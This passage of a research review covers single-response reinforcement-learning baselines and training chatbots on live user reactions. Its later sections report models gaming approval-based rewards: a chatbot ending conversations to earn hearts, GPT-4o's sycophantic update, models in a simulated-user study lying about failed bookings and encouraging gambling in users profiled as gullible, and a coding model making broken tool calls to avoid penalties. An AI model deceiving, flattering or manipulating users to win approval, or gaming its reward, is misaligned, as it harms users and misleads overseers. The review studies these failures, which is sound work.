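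Removing the baseline severely reduced accuracy in smaller runs tested on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Starting without the eight initial responses made early training unstable, and the model never fully caught up. SPO also beat A*-PO, which calculates V(x) from the starting model's responses and keeps it fixed. A fixed baseline may suit a policy that stays close to the reference policy, but these models moved far from it as they learned to use a tool.

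In GRPO's run, the share of responses in groups with identical rewards, from which GRPO learns nothing, rose from about 60% to over 80%. GRPO still nearly matched SPO on single answers, which suggests that the unused responses would not have helped much.

SPO's other advantage is speed, but the evidence for it comes from a simulation. When a few responses were very slow, collecting 24 responses took 486 seconds in groups and 112 seconds individually, a speedup of 4.35 times. The individual version started 48 responses and kept the first 24 to finish. If slow responses tend to come from hard problems, discarding them also skews the training data toward easier ones.

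### Long failures and borrowed baselines

*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in SPO's batch normalisation. SPO centres the advantages so that they average zero across responses, but its loss averages over tokens. If a batch contains a correct answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer of 900 tokens with an advantage of −1, the advantages average 0 over responses but −0.8 over tokens, so the batch mostly pushes probabilities down.

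SPO++ weights each response by its length when calculating the mean and standard deviation. In ten-step runs on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this change alone improved a combined measure of learning by 10.7 points. The full method also changes how the counts decay and limits the effect of negative advantages. Over whole training runs, it raised the average reward from 0.53 to 0.72 with a 0.8-billion-parameter model and from 0.52 to 0.68 with a 2-billion-parameter one. On mathematics with Python, where the mismatch between lengths and rewards may be smaller, the average reward rose only from 0.22 to 0.24.

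Another way to get a baseline from single responses is to use the rewards on other prompts. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first samples responses from the starting model to estimate how hard each prompt is. During training, it predicts each prompt's current success rate with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β. At each step, it chooses the β that best fits the latest rewards, then refines each prompt's estimate with a weighted average of the rewards on the other prompts. The chosen β generally falls as the model improves.

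They trained Qwen3-4B with 512 responses per step and tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Baseline | Responses per prompt | Training steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean (GRPO) | 8 | 300 | 47.1% |
| None | 1 | 300 | 19.2% |
| Mean of the whole batch | 1 | 300 | 43.1% |
| BASIS | 1 | 150 | 47.3% |

BASIS matched GRPO with half as many responses during training, not counting those it sampled beforehand. But when used with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that handles probability ratios differently, BASIS scored 48.1%, compared with 50.2% for the group mean and 49.5% for the simple batch mean.

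### When an older model wrote the responses

Fully online training is often impractical because generating and scoring a response can take minutes or hours. Developers therefore train on some responses from an older version of the model. The baseline then affects the final model, as it does in DRO.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the REINFORCE update applied to an older model's responses without correcting for their age. In fresh data, a failure that becomes less probable also appears less often, so training pushes against it less. In old data, the failure keeps appearing at the same rate, so training can keep lowering its probability without limit. A lower baseline counters this by giving more weight to successes and less to failures.

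Their formula for the final policy shows the effect. Suppose an older model gives one correct answer, A, half the time, another correct answer, B, 30% of the time, and a wrong answer, C, 20% of the time. Its success rate is 80%. Training on its responses until the policy stops changing gives these probabilities:

| Baseline | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
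| 0.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a baseline of 0, training imitates the correct answers. As the baseline rises, the policy concentrates on the answer that was already most common. Arnal and colleagues prove that any baseline below the older model's average reward leads to a policy at least as good as the older model. At or above that average, the policy typically collapses to a single response. Above it, the result also depends on where training started and can be worse than the older model. Losing B does no harm on this prompt, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and Arnal and colleagues argue that it needs to keep some variety to answer the others.

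They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a set of mathematics problems, and every 250 steps they replaced the model that generated the responses. For each prompt, they set the baseline to the average reward of eight responses plus an adjustment. All seven runs with no adjustment collapsed, while all seven with an adjustment of −0.1 stayed stable. Rewards were 1 and −1, so this adjustment amounts to lowering the estimated success rate by five percentage points. Raising the baseline made training collapse sooner. Lowering it by more than 0.1 kept training stable but slowed learning, so the best setting was just below the average.

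Lowering the baseline also trains the policy to imitate the old responses, as it does in DRO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show this for REINFORCE. The adjustment therefore works partly by keeping the policy close to the one that generated those responses.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that, in a separate test on old responses, the lowered baseline averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on four of them, including a 9-point gain on MATH500, but lower on the three sets of competition problems.

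Arnal and colleagues used eight responses per prompt rather than one, but their result matters for SPO. While a model is improving, SPO's estimate of its success rate lags behind the true rate, which keeps the baseline safely low. Subtracting the batch's average advantage then removes this safety margin, at least on average across prompts. Anyone who runs SPO on old responses may need to restore the margin after normalising.

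### Whether the loss or the freshness of the data matters more

Lanchantin and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO in the experiments that varied how often the generating model is updated. They ran DPO offline, semi-online and online, but GRPO only online, because they found no theoretical justification for training it on older responses. The chat scores below use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

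| | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Training on fresh responses mattered much more than the choice of loss. Moving DPO from offline to online added 5.0 points on Math500 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2, while switching from online DPO to online GRPO changed those scores by 0.6 and 7.9 points. It is also uncertain which loss is better, since GRPO was 3.9 points ahead on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge.

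On chat, as on mathematics, the responses did not have to come from the latest version of the model. Updating the generating model every ten steps gave nearly the full benefit. Updating it only every hundred steps made chat training too unstable, possibly because there were only 1,000 prompts and the model went through all of them every 32 steps.

Some of the chat gains may come from exploiting the reward model, which favoured longer answers. Responses got longer during online and semi-online training, although the researchers used length-corrected rewards to choose which version of each model to test. The mathematics results don't have this problem because a program checked the answers. Both losses compare responses to the same prompt, so the experiment does not show how fresher data would affect a single-response method.

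### Single responses in asynchronous training

Many training systems in 2026 are asynchronous, with some processors generating responses continuously while others update the model. Responses therefore arrive at different times, often from a version of the model that is several updates old. Single-response methods suit these systems well because they can use each response as soon as it is complete.

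*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is the cleanest test of how much accuracy is lost by using one response per prompt. It compared 128 prompts with one response each against 32 prompts with four each, using the same loss, data and delay of about four updates. The single-response version subtracted the mean reward of the batch, while the other subtracted the mean for each prompt. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.5 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with single responses remained stable for 6,000 updates, and its average score on two years of AIME problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%.

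A batch mean is a crude baseline. If the batch average is 0.5, a correct answer on the 80% prompt gets +0.5 instead of +0.2. FlashREINFORCE makes it work with three other measures:

- It scales each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the model wrote it.
- It discards a whole response if these probabilities have changed too much on average.
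- It averages the loss within each response first, so that a long failure counts no more than a short success.

The last measure addresses the problem Ruan and colleagues found in SPO. When Hu and colleagues went back to averaging over all tokens, responses grew longer until 45.3% of them hit the length limit.

FlashREINFORCE also beat ordinary GRPO on mathematics with Python, by 6.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.8 with a 30-billion one. The smaller model trained with GRPO stopped using Python. But since a group baseline did about as well in the controlled comparison, the improved loss probably explains most of these gains.

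*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a value network, as DRO does, and updates it twice for each update of the policy. The method, SAO, has been used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The table shows experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on two sets of competition problems.

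| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, last score before collapse | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO, ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One response, mean of the prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Ignoring outdated tokens improved GRPO by 9.3 points on AIME 2025, and replacing the group with single responses and a value network added another 3.8 points. The last row looks bad for methods that track each prompt's past rewards, but it does not test SPO, which starts with eight responses per prompt and adjusts how quickly it discounts old rewards.

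A value network can also give a baseline for a prompt it has never seen, which SPO's counts cannot. Hou and colleagues tested this in a simulated writing task with one response per prompt. A model judge gave a reward of 1 only to good responses in a particular style, and the researchers changed that style twice during training. SAO adapted faster than a method that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because that average reflected the old style for a while after each change.

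## Training on the reactions of live users

Live users react to few responses and choose which ones, whereas in the online experiments above a program or a model scored every response by the same rule. Companies that train on these reactions usually train a reward model to predict how a user will react to a single response, then use its predictions to score new responses during online training. The users' reactions are still single-trajectory data, but their flaws reach the policy through the reward model.

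### Predicting a heart reaction

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, a sixth of the rate at which Nam and colleagues found Google engineers using thumbs. Meta's researchers chose hearts because they had the strongest link with users coming back. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

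They built a dataset of one million examples, each with a response, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. They oversampled the responses with hearts to make up 10% of the data, and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label. As with BlenderBot, many of the responses without hearts were probably good.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a response that had received a heart above one that had not 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, and hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Some of the accuracy must therefore come from recognising the kind of conversation, much as a classifier in the writing and coding example could predict the rating from the topic.

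Another test avoids this problem by having ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when that version went live. The reward model was evidently good at predicting hearts, at least for chatbots that had not trained on its scores. But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

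### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons scored helpfulness, which had a weight of 0.7, and safety, which had a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

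| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the larger weight and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

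Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has an arbitrary zero point, but the score clearly fell further as the weight on hearts grew. Responses became more cheerful and stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The goodbyes arose because users often leave a heart as a conversation ends. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. With the larger weight, the chatbot began closing conversations that the user had not finished. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score,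 but they did not test this.

This fault comes largely from rating responses one at a time. A user who leaves a heart at the end of a conversation may be giving thanks for everything that came before, and the rating doesn't show which part prompted it. If the user had instead chosen between a goodbye and an answer to the same message, the earlier conversation would have been the same for both.

A smaller experiment by the same team suggests that the lack of pairs is not the main problem. The team kept one response at random from each pair in Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons and trained a reward model on those responses, labeled good or bad. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred responses than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. However, that dataset came from paid raters, so it lacks the biases of hearts that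 users choose whether to give.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

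OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account published on 2 May, reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

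This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. Neither account gives the weight on the thumbs reward, explains how the company turned clicks into a reward, or compares versions trained with and without that reward. Some of the problems also began before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

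OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small live test had gone well. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and that managers overruled it when the live test showed that users kept coming back.

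The live test was badly suited to finding this fault, because it measured the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs ratings, usage and users' choices between two responses shown side by side. OpenAI has not published these results separately, but the test would probably not have looked so positive if users had clearly preferred the old version in side-by-side choices. Training on pairs from the same users might therefore well have produced a sycophantic model too.

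Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with behaviour or personality could block a release, even when live tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would announce even small updates.

### KTO on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO to test the effects of training on user approval. Language models simulated the users and rated responses from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. After one pass of training, the new model held new conversations and the cycle repeated.

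They built four settings in which a harmful response could earn a high rating:

| Setting | What the user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | News that a booking succeeded, although the booking tool always fails | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A good experience after trying something risky | To leave out the risks |
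| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except for some in the advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it. Models trained to imitate the highest-rated conversations did too, although they learned more slowly, so KTO's loss is not the cause.

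In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward honest advice and a minority reward encouragement. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described members of the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

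How the experiment selects ratings may help explain why such a small group had so much influence. Only the top 6.25% count as thumbs-up examples, so if the 2% gave the highest ratings, their conversations could supply nearly a third of those examples. Real feedback could have the same effect if easily influenced users click thumbs-up more often than others.

The model learned to identify easily influenced users even when their profiles differed from those of other users only in favourite colour. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell the two groups apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of those with others.

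The remedies had mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little. The model did score better on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering with a judge.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful before each round. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the judge was less likely to notice. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, yet the model still learned from borderline ones.
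- **Testing the finished model.** Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. With 2% of users easily influenced, they showed none.

Paired comparisons would not have solved the problem, because a user who rewards encouragement to gamble would presumably also choose it over honest advice if shown both.

Simulated users cannot show how many real users would reward harm, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated ones do so. They also cannot show whether real conversations reveal who is easily influenced as clearly as these profiles did. The feedback was cleaner than real feedback, since one model rated every conversation on a consistent scale, whereas most people never rate anything. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter if even a few real users reward harm. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same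 year, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

### What real users approve of

Some evidence from real people supports this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a more balanced model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

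*Who's in Charge?* looks for a similar pattern in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. A classifier flagged conversations in which Claude's responses could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of being persecuted or scripting every message to a partner. In all three categories, the flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

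A smaller set of conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who had acted on the model's advice or moral judgments gave fewer and often expressed regret. Approval seems to fall only once people notice the harm, which may be long after they have rated the response.

These are correlations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response, and a thumbs-up may apply to the whole conversation. The researchers therefore also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, sampled 32 responses to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected responses were harmful about as often as responses picked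 at random, so the preference model neither shared the bias in users' ratings nor corrected for it. Its training differed from raw user approval in who judged the responses, what they were asked to look for, and perhaps the format of the labels, so it is hard to say why it did better.

### Who reacts, and to which responses

Other faults arise because rating is voluntary. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) explains that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave online reviews. Outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT's ratings have the same skew because, as *Constraining Participation* (2024) notes, neither the number nor the characteristics of the users who send feedback are public. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), written in collaboration with eBay, cites the GPT-4o update in arguing that feedback tools are an understudied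 part of how companies govern their models.

Like the copying data described earlier, thumbs by themselves cannot reveal how satisfied users are. Suppose 10,000 responses receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Two very different situations would produce these numbers:

| Responses users liked | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 40% | 1% | 1% |

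*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adds outside assumptions about how often people click each button and how much this varies by topic. In tests on UltraFeedback with simulated clicking, the method estimated the true share of good responses to within 4 to 13 percentage points, but it requires those assumptions to be roughly right.

The effect on training depends on what makes people click. If users like a response with probability g, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down in the logs is

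( g / (1 − g) ) · ( click rate when satisfied / click rate when dissatisfied )

If the second factor depends only on the prompt, it changes the ratio equally for every response to that prompt, so their order stays correct. A separate baseline for each prompt, as in DRO, can then correct much of the bias, and BCO's weights address the same kind of imbalance. But if the factor depends on the response, the order can be wrong. For example, a warm goodbye may get many more clicks than a useful question that satisfies the user just as much, and a correction based only on the prompt can't fix that.

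Choosing between two responses is usually voluntary too, so paired comparisons over-represent people who like giving feedback. But anyone who makes a choice has judged both responses, including the one they would never have rated on its own.

The users who rate responses can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because models improved and fewer users complained about simple failures, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. If so, reward models trained on ratings from different years would learn from different mixes of users, even if the public had not changed.

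### User signals in 2026

Meta has since become more cautious about using reactions as a reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, leave a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. Predictions of thumbs-up and of continuing agreed well with the main reward, yet the researchers judged user signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They found four biases:

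- Users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the reward model preferred long answers to questions.
- Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, when flattery and farewells are common.
- The balance of positive and negative labels varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could identify the use instead of judging the response.
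- The reward model relied too much on signs that the user was already happy earlier in the conversation.

All four come from comparing ratings across different moments or conversations. Having users choose between two responses to the same message would remove most of them. The team kept the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only as extra scores for selecting fine-tuning examples.

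Even with comparisons, Meta's policy learned to exploit a reward model. That model, trained on comparisons from user traffic, scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. Their live tests measure engagement, which is itself a form of approval, so a version that kept people talking by flattering them could still pass.

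Some habits had causes other than the reward. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns. Better ratings or paired comparisons would not have prevented this increase.

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said it was training its coding model, Composer, on live use and producing a new version every five hours. Cursor argues that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training with real users avoids a major source of error. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor can tell whether users keep an edit without asking them to rate it, which avoids much of the bias toward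 people who like to rate.

Composer still learned to exploit the reward by making broken tool calls, which escaped negative rewards, and by asking unnecessary clarifying questions instead of editing the code. Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. The difference probably comes from how each system treated a turn without a reaction. Meta labelled it 0, the same as a response that failed to please the user, so a useful question counted as a failure. At Cursor, asking a question was safer because it postponed an edit that might have earned a negative reward.
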